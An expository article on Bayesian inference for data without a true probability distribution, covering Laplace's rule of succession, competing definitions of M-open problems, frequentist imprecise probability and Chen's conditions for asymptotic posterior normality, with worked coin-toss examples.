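# Bayesian inference when the data have no true probability distribution

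## Bayesian updating and the role usually given to a true distribution

Bayesian inference is a branch of statistics that expresses uncertainty as probabilities and uses a single rule to update them as data come in. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject Richard Price published in 1763, after Bayes's death. Pierre-Simon Laplace found the same method about a decade later, apparently independently, and brought it into wide use. In the usual presentation, an unknown probability distribution produced the data. The statistician lists candidates for that distribution, and the rule shifts belief towards the true one.

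Assuming a true distribution works well enough for a tossed coin, but less well for share prices, weather records or sensor output. Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, argue that data like these may not come from any probability distribution (they call such problems M-open), and that Bayesian methods can handle them anyway. To judge that, we need to know which parts of Bayesian inference depend on a true distribution. The coin is a good example to start with because every step can be done by hand.

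### A coin with an unknown chance of heads

Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and $\theta$ is the coin's chance of heads. A statistician with no reason to favour any value of $\theta$ can spread belief evenly between 0 and 1. This spread of belief before seeing the data is called the prior distribution, and here it is uniform.

Now suppose four tosses give 1101. If $\theta$ were 0.5, this string would have probability 0.0625. If $\theta$ were 0.75, it would have probability $0.75^3 \times 0.25$, or about 0.105. In general a particular string with $k$ ones in $n$ tosses has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Statisticians call this expression the likelihood when they keep the string fixed and let $\theta$ vary. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one:

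$$p(\theta \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int_0^1 p(x \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior distribution, which describes belief about $\theta$ after seeing the data. With the uniform prior, the posterior is the Beta$(k+1,\,n-k+1)$ distribution. For the data 1101, it is Beta(4, 2), which peaks at 0.75 and has mean 2/3.

Usually one cares less about $\theta$ than about the next toss. Averaging the chance of heads over the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution, and for this coin the answer is very simple: the next toss is a one with probability

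$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives a probability of 1/2 that the next toss is 1 before any data, and 2/3 after 1101. The prior matters most when data are few. Rasmussen (2016), in *Discrete Binary Distributions*, compares two learners who have each seen a single 1. The learner with a uniform prior gives the next 1 probability 2/3, while the learner with a Beta(3, 3) prior, which favours values near 1/2, gives it 4/7.

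The denominator of Bayes' rule deserves a name of its own. It is the probability of the whole string, averaged over all values of $\theta$ by their prior weights, and the full set of such probabilities is the prior predictive distribution, also known as the Bayesian mixture. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, work it out for the uniform prior as

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

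which for 1101 comes to 1/20. One can reach the same number by forecasting one toss at a time. The rule of succession gives the four results of 1101 probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5 as they arrive, and these multiply to 1/20. So the prior predictive distribution is nothing more than the chain of posterior predictive forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. The unit is the nat. A forecaster who gave probability 0.9 to the actual outcome loses 0.105 nats, and one who gave it 0.1 loses 2.303. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over a string depends only on the probability of the string as a whole: on 1101 the rule of succession loses $\ln 20$, about 3.00 nats. Someone who said 1/2 every time would have lost 2.77. (The gap between a forecaster and the best of a set of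 rivals on the same data is called regret.)

Kullback-Leibler divergence is an average of such gaps. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

the expected extra log loss from forecasting with $q$ when the outcomes follow $p$. Forecasting 0.5 for a coin whose chance of heads is really 0.75 costs 0.131 nats per toss on average. The divergence is not symmetric: swap the two coins and the cost is 0.144.

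Log loss requires only a forecast and an outcome. The divergence can compare any two distributions, but it can measure how far a model is from the truth only if there is a true distribution to average over.

### What a frequentist means by confidence

The main alternative to Bayesian inference is frequentist, or classical, statistics, which puts probabilities on data and not on parameters. Its central object is the sampling distribution, which describes how a statistic would vary if one repeatedly drew the data from the same probability distribution. For example, if one tosses a fair coin 100 times, records the share of heads, and repeats this many times, the shares will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

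Suppose one such run of 100 tosses gives 60 heads. A common frequentist method yields a 95% confidence interval for $\theta$ of about 0.50 to 0.70. The 95% means that over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of the intervals produced by this method would contain the true value. The textbook chapter *Bayesian Inference* explains why a frequentist can't say that $\theta$ has a 95% probability of lying between 0.50 and 0.70. The true $\theta$ is a fixed number, so it either lies in that range or it doesn't.

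The Bayesian posterior for the same data, Beta(61, 41), puts 95% of its probability between about 0.50 and 0.69. This is nearly the same as the earlier interval, but here 95% is the probability that $\theta$ lies in the interval given these 100 tosses, and it does not involve any other tosses.

### Where a true distribution comes in

In the textbook account, both frequentists and Bayesians suppose that a true distribution generated the data. Kleijn (2021), in *Frequentist limits from Bayesian statistics*, sums up the contrast by saying that frequentists assume a true distribution behind the data, while Bayesians formulate belief about the distribution that generated the data.

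The usual meaning of $\theta$ already assumes a true distribution. Calling $\theta$ "the chance of heads" treats it as an unknown fact about the coin. When Rathmanner and Hutter derive the rule of succession, they assume a true chance that stays constant while belief about it changes. A posterior probability of 95% for the range 0.50 to 0.69 is then the probability that the true chance lies in that range. If the tosses follow no probability law, it is unclear what the 95% refers to.

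The phrase "almost surely", which accompanies most theorems about Bayesian learning, also refers to a true distribution. It means "with probability one", so its meaning depends on which probability distribution is used. The classic example is a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. In the theorem, a value of $\theta$ is drawn at random from the prior, and then data are drawn independently from the distribution specified by that $\theta$. If different values of $\theta$ always give different distributions, then, under very general technical conditions, the posterior concentrates around the drawn value with probability one. That probability is calculated under the joint distribution of $\theta$ and the data, which is built from the statistician's own prior and likelihood.

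How reassuring Doob's theorem is depends on the prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that if a prior puts all its weight on $\theta = 0$, the posterior stays at zero forever, so someone who holds that prior can never learn any other value. Doob's theorem still holds in this case because the prior gives all other values probability zero. Miller accepts the example but thinks it misses the point, because with a prior density that is positive everywhere on an ordinary finite-dimensional parameter space, the exceptions form a set of zero volume. The theorem still doesn't identify those exceptions, so nobody can use it to check a particular value of $\theta$.

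Later guarantees fix this by referring to the truth more directly. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, build on a result of Lorraine Schwartz from the 1960s. If the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the true distribution, the posterior concentrates on distributions that give nearly the same cumulative probabilities as the true one. Rathmanner and Hutter report a bound on the speed of learning. If a countable list of models includes the true one with prior weight $w$, the expected squared distance between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities, summed over all future time, is at most $\ln(1/w)$. For a weight of 0.01, the bound is 4.6. But the expectation is taken under the true model, and the list has to contain that model.

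Kleijn (2022), in *The frequentist theory of Bayesian statistics*, calls a wrong model family, one that does not contain the true distribution, "a distinctly frequentist issue", although Bayesians often use wrong models. The remark makes sense because a prior spreads a total probability of one over the family, which leaves none for the possibility that the truth lies outside it. Concern about that possibility has to come from someone who looks at the prior from outside.

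### What the calculation needs

The earlier step from 1101 to Beta(4, 2) used four digits, a formula for the likelihood and a prior. It didn't use the coin's true chance of heads or assume that the coin has one. The integral in the denominator runs over candidate values of $\theta$, not over other data sets that might have turned up. In the words of *Bayesian Inference*, "x is fixed and known and θ is uncertain". Clarke and Chanda draw the stronger conclusion that Bayesians strictly need only a likelihood to form a posterior, and that the likelihood need not come from a model of how the data arose.

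Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability for the next outcome after any string of zeros and ones, even if the outcomes are not independent. His own sunrise example illustrates this, though not in the way he intended. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, counted 1,826,213 sunrises, and gave the next one a probability of 1,826,214/1,826,215. Laplace knew that sunrises are not independent trials, and he added that anyone who understood the mechanism would be far more confident.

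Bayes' rule requires only that the denominator not be zero. If every model with positive prior weight gives the observed data probability zero, the rule gives zero divided by zero. With continuous data, each exact value has probability zero anyway, and the general theory determines the posterior except on a set of data that has probability zero under the prior predictive distribution. The appendix to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) explains that a frequentist who believes in some other true distribution therefore has to check that the data won't fall in that set. For the coin with a uniform prior, the denominator $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$ is positive for every finite string, so every finite string has a posterior.

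### Two sequences that no coin produced

Two sequences help to separate the calculation from the story about the coin. The alternating sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The doubling-block sequence alternates runs of ones and zeros with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on: 1, 00, 1111, 00000000, .... The share of ones in the alternating sequence settles at one half. In the doubling-block sequence, the share is one third after 63 terms and about two thirds after 127, and it keeps swinging between those levels forever, so there is no long-run frequency that could stand in for "the chance of a one".

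Feed the first 100 terms of the alternating sequence to the statistician with the uniform prior. There are 50 ones, so the posterior is Beta(51, 51). Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{103}} \approx 0.049.$$

The posterior puts about 95% of its probability on values of $\theta$ between 0.40 and 0.60, and the posterior predictive probability that term 101 is a one is exactly 0.5. Yet term 101 is plainly going to be a zero. Over the 100 terms, the rule of succession's total log loss is 71.4 nats, slightly more than the 69.3 from predicting 1/2 each time. A forecaster who spotted the pattern at the start would have had no loss.

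The calculation is correct. The likelihood depends on the data only through the number of ones, so each of the roughly $10^{29}$ strings with 50 ones in 100 places leads to this same posterior. The posterior therefore ignores the order of the terms, which is what matters here. Every model in the family treats the tosses as independent, so the hypothesis that the terms alternate has prior weight zero, and Bayes' rule cannot make a zero weight positive.

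If the statistician gives strict alternation a prior weight of 0.01 and the coin model the remaining 0.99, the posterior weight of alternation is 59% after six terms, because the coin model gives those terms probability 1/140 and strict alternation gives them probability one. After ten terms it is 97%. But the statistician had to think of the pattern first, and real data may have no pattern.

Most practising statisticians are used to working with models they don't believe. Andrew Gelman, a prominent Bayesian, writes in the blog post *bayesian inference is not what you think it is* (2025) that he can't recall ever accepting a hypothesis as true in hundreds of applied projects, and that false models help people learn about the world. This is a fair description of practice, but it doesn't explain how to interpret the 0.5 and the 0.049. Both numbers followed correctly from the prior, the likelihood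 and the data, but there was no coin for them to describe. If no probability law produced the data, what are the probabilities in a posterior about, and why should anyone rely on them?

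## What it can mean that data have no true distribution

Statisticians mean several different things when they say that no probability law produced the data. The label for such data, M-open, comes from *Bayesian Theory*, a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in which M is the list of models that an analyst wants to compare. Bernardo and Smith described three views that an analyst can take of the list. Later authors kept the names of these views but changed the definitions, so two papers on M-open problems may be about quite different problems.

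### Three views of a list of models

*Model selection as point estimation* (Gutiérrez-Peña, 2022) restates the original definitions, which are about the analyst's beliefs. In the M-closed view, the analyst believes that one model on the list is true but doesn't know which. In the M-completed view (many later authors write M-complete), the analyst has a separate, fuller belief model and judges the models on the list against it. For example, a hydrologist might trust a large simulation of a river but still compare three short formulas because they are easier to use. In the M-open view, the analyst has the list but no fuller belief model, perhaps for lack of time or competence. Giving the models probabilities of being true makes sense only in the M-closed view.

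These definitions do not concern how the data arose. An analyst could turn an M-open problem into an M-complete one by writing down a belief model, without any change to the data.

*A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) stays close to this usage. It distinguishes the belief model, which an analyst learns from data, from the true model, whose properties a theorist stipulates. An analyst can use a belief model without assuming that its target is random. In the survey's account, the M-open analyst declines to build a belief model, convinced that any such model would describe future data badly. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) has a similar scheme, in which an analyst who takes the M-completed view gives up the idea of a true model but keeps a reference model, and one who takes the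 M-open view uses neither.

Other authors assume a true distribution even in the M-open case, so an M-open problem is for them a problem with a misspecified model. For Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, a true model exists in all three cases. It is missing from the list of candidate models in the M-complete and M-open cases, and in the M-open case the analyst can't specify its form either. Yao estimates how well each model would predict new data by leaving out one observation at a time, fitting the model to the rest and scoring its forecast of the missing one. This procedure, the basis of stacking (a way of weighting models by their predictions), treats the left-out observations as stand-ins for fresh draws from the true distribution, which nobody has to specify. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) also uses M-open to mean that the true density lies outside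 the model family, and aims for the parameter value that brings the family closest to that density.

*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) uses "data generating process" to mean the beliefs that the analyst would hold about the observations after unlimited reflection. Under this definition, a problem is M-open because any model that a real person can write down only approximates those beliefs.

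Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, define M-open more strictly. For them, an M-open problem has no true model, while an M-complete problem has one that we can imagine but can't write down. Suppose a forecaster compares three models of daily rainfall and believes rain follows some law, but has no idea how to state it. This problem is M-open for Gutiérrez-Peña and for Yao, but M-complete for Clarke and colleagues. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) contains both usages. It says the two classes differ mainly in whether anyone has formulated an acceptable belief model, but then says an approximate model can't be correct in an M-open problem because there is no true one.

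Clarke and Chanda make the strongest claim. They imagine a data generator whose outcomes "do not arise from a stochastic process", that is, from any collection of random variables with joint probabilities. They also give a weaker version, that no model can be "usefully and safely identified", and treat this as equivalent to "there is no true model". The two are not equivalent, because a true model could exist even if no one could identify it. The stronger claim also faces an objection that the weaker one avoids.

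### The point-mass objection

Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms, found two conditions under which a family of joint distributions, one for each finite set of observations, belongs to a single stochastic process. Clarke and Chanda cite both. The permutation condition requires that reordering the variables only reorder the distribution's arguments. The marginalisation condition requires that summing the last variable out of the distribution for $X_1, \dots, X_n$ give the distribution for $X_1, \dots, X_{n-1}$.

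Now take any fixed sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and set

$$P(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n) = 1 \quad \text{for every } n.$$

This is a point mass, which puts all the probability on one sequence. Summing out $X_n$ leaves probability one on the first $n-1$ terms, and reordering the variables leaves probability one on the reordered string, so both conditions hold. Every possible data set is therefore a draw from a stochastic process, including the alternating sequence, the doubling-block sequence and any record of share prices.

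Clarke and Chanda are unsure whether failing Kolmogorov's conditions would be enough to make a data generator M-open. A single sequence can't fail these conditions, because failing them takes a set of separately stated distributions. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question on a one-question form, but only 50% answer yes when the same question opens a two-question form. The distribution for the pair of answers then has a marginal of 50% for the first answer, which doesn't match the 60% from the one-question form. But each form still has a distribution of its own, so the example shows two distributions that disagree rather than data without a distribution. A stream that runs once has only one form, so this mismatch can't arise.

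The point mass is a cheat, because nobody could have stated it before seeing the data. Suppose a Bayesian instead puts a point mass on each of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ zeros and ones and gives them all the same prior weight. This list contains a true distribution whatever the data turn out to be. But whatever the data so far, half of the surviving strings continue with a one, so the posterior predictive probability of a one is always 1/2. The forecaster learns nothing that helps predict the next digit, and would do just as well by saying 1/2 every time without looking at the data.

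So a true distribution in this trivial sense always exists, but it is useless. The claim that data have no true distribution has substance only if it means that they have no distribution with some further property, such as being simple enough to state in advance or giving each outcome a stable chance. The meaning of the claim depends heavily on which property is chosen.

### No usable law can be written down

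On the weakest reading, a law may exist, but nobody can write down a useful one. Clarke and Chanda give the example of turning the world's great books into one long string of characters and trying to predict a new book. They accept that some predictions are possible, maybe even non-trivial ones, but doubt that any model could usefully predict the next great novel. Clarke and colleagues had earlier used the collected works of Shakespeare as an example. Shakespeare certainly generated that string of letters, but they see no sense in modelling how he did it. They think the same of the nucleotides in a chromosome and of a consumer's purchases over time.

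These examples are more convincing about what people can write down than about what exists. Someone who regards a novelist's brain as a partly random physical system can hold that there is a law for the next letter, though a hopelessly complicated one. Clarke and Chanda put that situation in a different class, since they count a problem as M-complete even if its true model is too complicated for anyone to conceptualise. They place protein synthesis in that class because a biologist may be convinced that a model exists and that one can approximate it in some circumstances. The difference between the protein and the novel then seems to be how convinced people are that a model exists.

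Clarke and Chanda more or less concede this. They write that the term M-open "is not precisely defined", and that two people may reasonably disagree about whether a data set is M-open or M-complete. For example, Clarke and colleagues suggested that another statistician's example of an M-open problem was really a very complex M-complete one. Looking at the data can't settle the matter either. Clarke and Chanda think M-open data can't have any clear pattern, even pure noise, because a modeller could use the fact that data look like draws from a normal distribution.

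### Frequencies that never settle

A sharper reading is that the data's relative frequencies do not converge in the long run. Richard von Mises, who developed the frequency theory of probability from 1919 onwards, defined the probability of an event as the limit of its relative frequency in an infinite sequence. The relative frequency of ones in the doubling-block sequence has no limit, so on this definition a one has no probability.

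Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, build on work by Victor Ivanenko to show what can take its place. Like von Mises, they start from a sequence and not from a probability law. They then replace the single limit with the set of limit points, which are the values that the relative frequency keeps coming back to, as closely as one likes, however far the sequence has run. If $r_n$ is the share of ones in the first $n$ terms, the lower and upper probabilities of a one are the smallest and largest limit points:

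$$\underline{P}(1) = \liminf_{n\to\infty} r_n, \qquad \overline{P}(1) = \limsup_{n\to\infty} r_n.$$

For the doubling-block sequence these are easy to find. The $m$th block ends at term $2^m - 1$. If $m$ is even, the share of ones at that point is exactly 1/3. If $m$ is odd, it is

$$\frac{2^{m+1}-1}{3\,(2^m-1)},$$

which tends to 2/3. Between these turning points the share moves in ever smaller steps, so it passes close to every value on the way, and the set of limit points is the whole interval from 1/3 to 2/3. For the alternating sequence the set contains only 1/2, and the theory gives back an ordinary probability.

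The two ends of the interval can be read as insurance premiums. Suppose an insurer pays out 1 whenever a one arrives and charges a fixed premium per term. At a premium of 0.5, the insurer is 10.5 ahead after 63 terms and 21.5 behind after 127, and its average loss returns to about 1/6 per term at the end of every later run of ones. The lowest premium that prevents this recurring average loss is 2/3, the upper probability. The highest premium a customer can pay without a recurring average loss is 1/3, the lower end of the interval.

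Bayes' rule also carries over. To find the probability of $A$ given $B$, Fröhlich and colleagues count how often $A$ occurs among the terms where $B$ occurs. They prove that, as long as the lower probability of $B$ is above zero, the upper and lower values of this conditional frequency are the highest and lowest results of applying Bayes' rule to each probability in the set, a procedure called the generalised Bayes rule. For example, if the ones in the doubling-block sequence are coloured alternately red and blue, the share of red among all terms keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 1/3, but the share of red among the ones settles at 1/2. Conditioning each probability in the set on "one" also gives 1/2.

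Conversely, if there are finitely many possible outcomes, then for any coherent system of upper prices one can construct a sequence whose frequencies give exactly those prices. A person whose beliefs are expressed as a set of probabilities can therefore be understood as reasoning about the frequencies in some such sequence.

Peter Walley and Terrence Fine had tried something similar in 1982. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes how they estimated a lower probability as the lowest relative frequency at any sample size between $k(n)$ and $n$, where $k(n)$ grows without limit. With $k(n)$ near $\sqrt{n}$, the estimate from the first 127 terms of the doubling-block sequence is exactly 1/3. Walley and Fine, however, held that each trial has an imprecise tendency to turn out one way or the other. Fröhlich and colleagues find it unclear what such a tendency means, and their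 own probabilities describe only the sequence.

No finite record can show whether a frequency will converge, so it is hard to establish whether real data behave like this. The law of large numbers doesn't help, because its "with probability one" assumes that the data have a true distribution, which is the point in question. Fröhlich and colleagues point out that even the mathematical claim that "almost all" sequences converge depends on how one measures the size of a set of sequences. Frequencies converge in nearly all sequences on the usual measure, but in almost none on a standard topological notion of size. They conclude that neither result bears on which sequences people will meet in practice. For that they rely on measurement records that Gorban collected, in which frequencies kept drifting over very long periods.

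*On Individual Risk* (2014) defends the limit by arguing that the behaviour of real repeated trials gives its existence some support, though it accepts that this "must remain an assumption". *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) attributes drifting frequencies to imperfect repetition. It treats the limit as the value one would find by repeating exactly the same conditions forever, which real experiments only approximate. This explanation works well for dice but is harder to apply to share prices, because nobody can say which conditions would have to stay fixed to repeat a day's trading.

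Fröhlich and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that no finite stretch of a sequence has any bearing on its limit points. The interval from 1/3 to 2/3 describes the infinite doubling-block sequence, and someone with 127 terms needs extra assumptions to get there. (Like the coin model, the interval also ignores the order of the terms.)

Frequencies that never settle are compatible with a probability law, even one that is not a point mass. Suppose someone tosses a coin whose chance of a one is 0.9 wherever the doubling-block sequence has a one, and 0.1 everywhere else. The tosses are independent and the law can be stated in one line, but with probability one the share of ones swings between about 0.37 and 0.63 forever. So this reading rules out only a stable chance. Fröhlich and colleagues would answer that a chance that changes over time begs the question of what "probability"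 means. That answer is strong for someone who already defines probability by frequency, but much weaker for anyone else.

### Data that respond to the forecasts

A published forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of a bank failure can help cause the failure. Fröhlich and colleagues mention such feedback loops as one reason stable frequencies break down when the data come from deliberate human activity.

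Suppose a forecaster uses Laplace's rule of succession, and a data generator produces a 1 whenever the forecaster assigns probability less than 1/2 to a 1, and a 0 otherwise. The first forecast is 1/2, so the first term is 0. The second forecast is 1/3, so the second term is 1. The third forecast is 1/2 again, so the third term is 0, and the fourth is 2/5, so the fourth term is 1. The sequence continues to alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

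In hindsight, the hypothesis of strict alternation fits the record perfectly. But a forecaster who had relied on it would have assigned probability zero to a one on the first term, and the first term would then have been a one. The point mass on the alternating sequence therefore matches the recorded data but misdescribes the process that produced them. That process has a rule for the outcomes given the forecasts, but no single law for the outcomes holds whatever the forecaster does. This reading withstands the point-mass objection better than the others because it is a claim about the data generator, not about any one sequence.

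### No objective chances at all

The broadest version of the claim is that no data set has a true distribution, not even a series of coin tosses. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti wrote that "Probability does not exist", and *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) explains that he meant it does not exist in any non-subjective sense. On this view, a forecast for the next toss is not an estimate of a real chance in the coin. This view may be right, but it applies equally to coin tosses and stock exchange data, so it can't explain what makes streaming data special.

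### Which reading each position needs

Clarke and Chanda treat the posterior as a function of data that are fixed numbers, which one can call the deterministic-input view. This view doesn't need any of these denials, or Clarke and Chanda's own claim that the data lie outside the class of stochastic processes. It is enough that the analyst does not assume that the data come from a probability law. The point-mass objection doesn't apply to someone who merely declines to make that assumption, so the strong reading of M-open is best understood as a no-distribution setting in this sense.

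Statisticians who assume an unknown true distribution can accept that nobody can write it down, but need not accept any stronger claim. Followers of de Finetti must deny that any data have objective chances. A third group treats models as experts, meaning sources of forecasts that nobody has to believe, and measures regret on whatever data arrive. They only have to avoid assuming a probability law, and they can work with data whose frequencies never settle. Data that respond to forecasts are harder for them. They can still compute the regret, but it compares the forecaster with the experts on data that would have been different if the forecaster had followed one of the experts.

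## The view that a posterior is a function of fixed data

Clarke and Chanda sum up the deterministic-input view as "deterministic data in, probabilistic inferences out". On their account, the uncertainty one had about the data becomes uncertainty about the parameter or the next observation.

This view is attractive for streaming data because it avoids the risk of assigning the data the wrong distribution. But most functions that turn data into probabilities are worthless, so anyone who holds this view needs a result about how posteriors behave that doesn't require a true distribution. Clarke and Chanda use a 1985 theorem about the shape of posteriors.

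### The map from data to posterior

Fix a prior $\pi$ and a likelihood $p(x \mid \theta)$. For data $x$, integrate the posterior density from Bayes' rule over any set $A$ of parameter values:

$$\Pi_x(A) = \int_A p(\theta \mid x)\,d\theta.$$

For each fixed data string $x$, the posterior assigns a probability to each set of parameter values. For the coin with a uniform prior, the posterior probability that $\theta$ is above 1/2 is 13/16 given the string 1101 and 3/16 given 0010. These are probabilities of a set of parameter values, and the strings themselves have none.

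A function for streaming data should also give the same answer however the stream is cut up. Suppose $x$ arrives first and $y$ second. Each model gives the pair the probability $p(x \mid \theta)\,p(y \mid x, \theta)$. Updating on $x$ multiplies the prior by the first factor and rescales. Updating the result on $y$ multiplies by the second factor and rescales again. Since rescaling only changes a constant, the final density is proportional to

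$$p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta) = p(x, y \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta),$$

which is what one gets by updating on both at once. With 1101, the uniform prior becomes Beta(3, 1) after 11 and Beta(4, 2) after the remaining 01. The argument requires each model's probabilities for long strings to agree with its probabilities for short ones. The analyst can guarantee that when writing the models down, so it is no assumption about where the data came from.

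This view requires the analyst to keep all the data, or a summary that gives the same posterior. Clarke and Chanda limit how much of the past enters each posterior, because a long stream is too big to store and reprocess. If the analyst keeps only the last two terms of 1101 and starts again from the uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(2, 2), with mean 1/2 instead of 2/3. This posterior is still a function of fixed data, but a different function from the one that uses all four terms.

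### A theorem about functions

Since Laplace, statisticians have known that posteriors tend towards a bell shape as data accumulate. The usual statement of this result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, assumes that the data are random. In the version given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, the data follow a distribution with true parameter $\theta_0$, and the gap between the rescaled posterior density and a normal density shrinks to zero almost surely under that distribution. The true distribution also determines the width of the bell, through an average called the Fisher information at $\theta_0$.

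Chan-Fu Chen's 1985 theorem reaches a similar conclusion from three conditions. For a single parameter, let $h_n$ be the logarithm of the posterior density after $n$ observations, and suppose it has a peak at $m_n$, where its slope is zero and it curves downwards. Define a width from that curvature:

$$\sigma_n^2 = -\frac{1}{h_n''(m_n)}.$$

Bernardo and Smith's textbook calls the conditions steepness, smoothness and concentration.

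- Steepness: $\sigma_n$ tends to zero, so the peak becomes ever sharper.
- Smoothness: for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a distance $r$ such that, once $n$ is large enough, the curvature anywhere within $r$ of the peak differs from the curvature at the peak by a factor between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$.
- Concentration: for any distance $r$, however small, the posterior probability of lying within $r$ of the peak tends to one.

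If the first two conditions hold, the third holds exactly when $(\theta - m_n)/\sigma_n$ tends to a standard normal distribution. Zhang and Shaby (2021), in *Asymptotic posterior normality of the generalized extreme value distribution*, give the version for several parameters, with matrices in place of $\sigma_n^2$.

None of this mentions chance. Once the data are on the page, $h_n$ is an ordinary function of $\theta$, and one can check the conditions with calculus. For the coin with a uniform prior and $k$ ones in $n$ terms, the peak is at $k/n$ and

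$$\sigma_n^2 = \frac{(k/n)(1 - k/n)}{n}.$$

This is at most $1/(4n)$, so steepness holds for any sequence with at least one 1 and one 0. Smoothness holds as long as the share of ones stays away from 0 and 1: if the peak is at 1/3, for example, moving $\theta$ by 0.01 changes the curvature by about 3%, whatever $n$ is. Concentration holds for every sequence of zeros and ones. The variance of the posterior never exceeds $1/(4(n+3))$, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of being further than $r$ from the posterior mean is then at most

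$$\frac{1}{4r^2(n+3)}.$$

For any string of 10,000 zeros and ones, whatever produced it, at least 99% of the posterior probability lies within 0.05 of the posterior mean.

A sketch of the proof shows how each condition is used. Near the peak, smoothness makes the log density almost a parabola, so the density is almost a normal curve with height $p_n$ and width $\sigma_n$. Steepness makes the width tiny compared with $r$, so almost all of the normal curve fits inside the neighbourhood. The probability near the peak is therefore close to $p_n\sigma_n\sqrt{2\pi}$. Since no probability exceeds one, $p_n\sigma_n$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.3989, in the limit, and it reaches that value only if all the probability collects near the peak.

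### Sequences that fail the conditions

The conditions restrict the data even though they don't mention probability. *Asymptotic Expansions of Posterior Expectations, Distributions and Densities for Stochastic Processes* (Crowder, 1988) uses the model $y_i = \theta y_{i-1} + e_i$ as an example, with standard normal errors $e_i$ and $|\theta| > 1$. With a flat prior on $\theta$, the posterior is exactly normal, and its variance is one divided by the sum of the squares of all the values before the last. If the data are the fixed sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., the posterior is centred at 1/2, because each term is half the one before. But the terms shrink so fast that the sum of squares stays below 4/3. The posterior standard deviation therefore never falls below 0.866, and steepness fails.

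A sequence of all ones breaks the coin model in another way. The posterior density is $(n+1)\theta^n$, which is highest at the edge, $\theta = 1$, where its slope isn't zero. As $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates near that edge, and its shape approaches an exponential distribution rather than a normal one. *Normal approximation for the posterior in exponential families* (2022), which bounds the error of the normal approximation, calls data "typical" if they keep the peak well away from the boundary. It also notes that its assumptions about the peak are implicitly assumptions about the data.

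Smoothness fails if the ones come only at terms 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The share of ones then tends to zero, and any fixed distance $r$ eventually covers values of $\theta$ many times larger than the peak. The posterior still becomes normal eventually, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Convergence is very slow, though. After 1,024 terms, 11 of them ones, the posterior's skewness is 0.57 (a normal distribution has none), and it takes more than $10^{29}$ terms to fall below 0.2.

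Concentration can fail only if a posterior has weight far from its peak. Suppose the statistician writes the coin's chance of heads as $\phi^2$, with $\phi$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. If a third of the terms are ones, the posterior has equal peaks near −0.58 and 0.58. Both are steep and smooth, but each holds only half the probability. The problem is easy to spot here, but Weng and Tsai (2008) say in *Asymptotic posterior normality for multiparameter problems* that the third condition is in general the hardest to check, because it concerns the likelihood everywhere except near the peak. Zhang and Shaby faced this difficulty with extreme-value distributions, which model floods and other rare events. To show that the probability away from the peak vanishes, they had to divide the parameter space into five regions and treat each separately.

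Zhang and Shaby assume that their data are random draws and prove that the conditions hold almost surely. Crowder follows a similar order, first proving lemmas in what the paper calls "non-stochastic form" and introducing a true distribution only for the final theorem. In both papers, the true distribution guarantees that the data will almost certainly meet the conditions. For a simple model, someone who already has the data can inspect the likelihood directly. But finite data can't establish whether the conditions hold, just as they can't establish a limiting frequency.

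### A peak that never settles

Two published restatements of the theorem add the assumption that the peak of the likelihood converges to a fixed value $\theta_0$, which would rule out the doubling-block sequence. One is by Zhang and Shaby, and the other is in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023), a paper on how much weight the analysis of a clinical trial should give to earlier trials. If this assumption were essential, the theorem would be much less useful when the data have no true distribution, because nothing then guarantees that estimates converge.

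The convergence assumption isn't essential. Zhang and Shaby state the theorem for the peak of the likelihood, so they have to handle the prior separately. Their proof uses convergence only to show that the prior is almost flat near the peak. A uniform prior is flat everywhere. More generally, any prior that is continuous and positive on a closed interval containing all the peaks, with some margin at each end, is nearly flat over short enough distances anywhere in that interval. They also say that Chen's original version uses the peak of the posterior. In that version the prior is already part of $h_n$, and the argument above doesn't require $m_n$ to converge.

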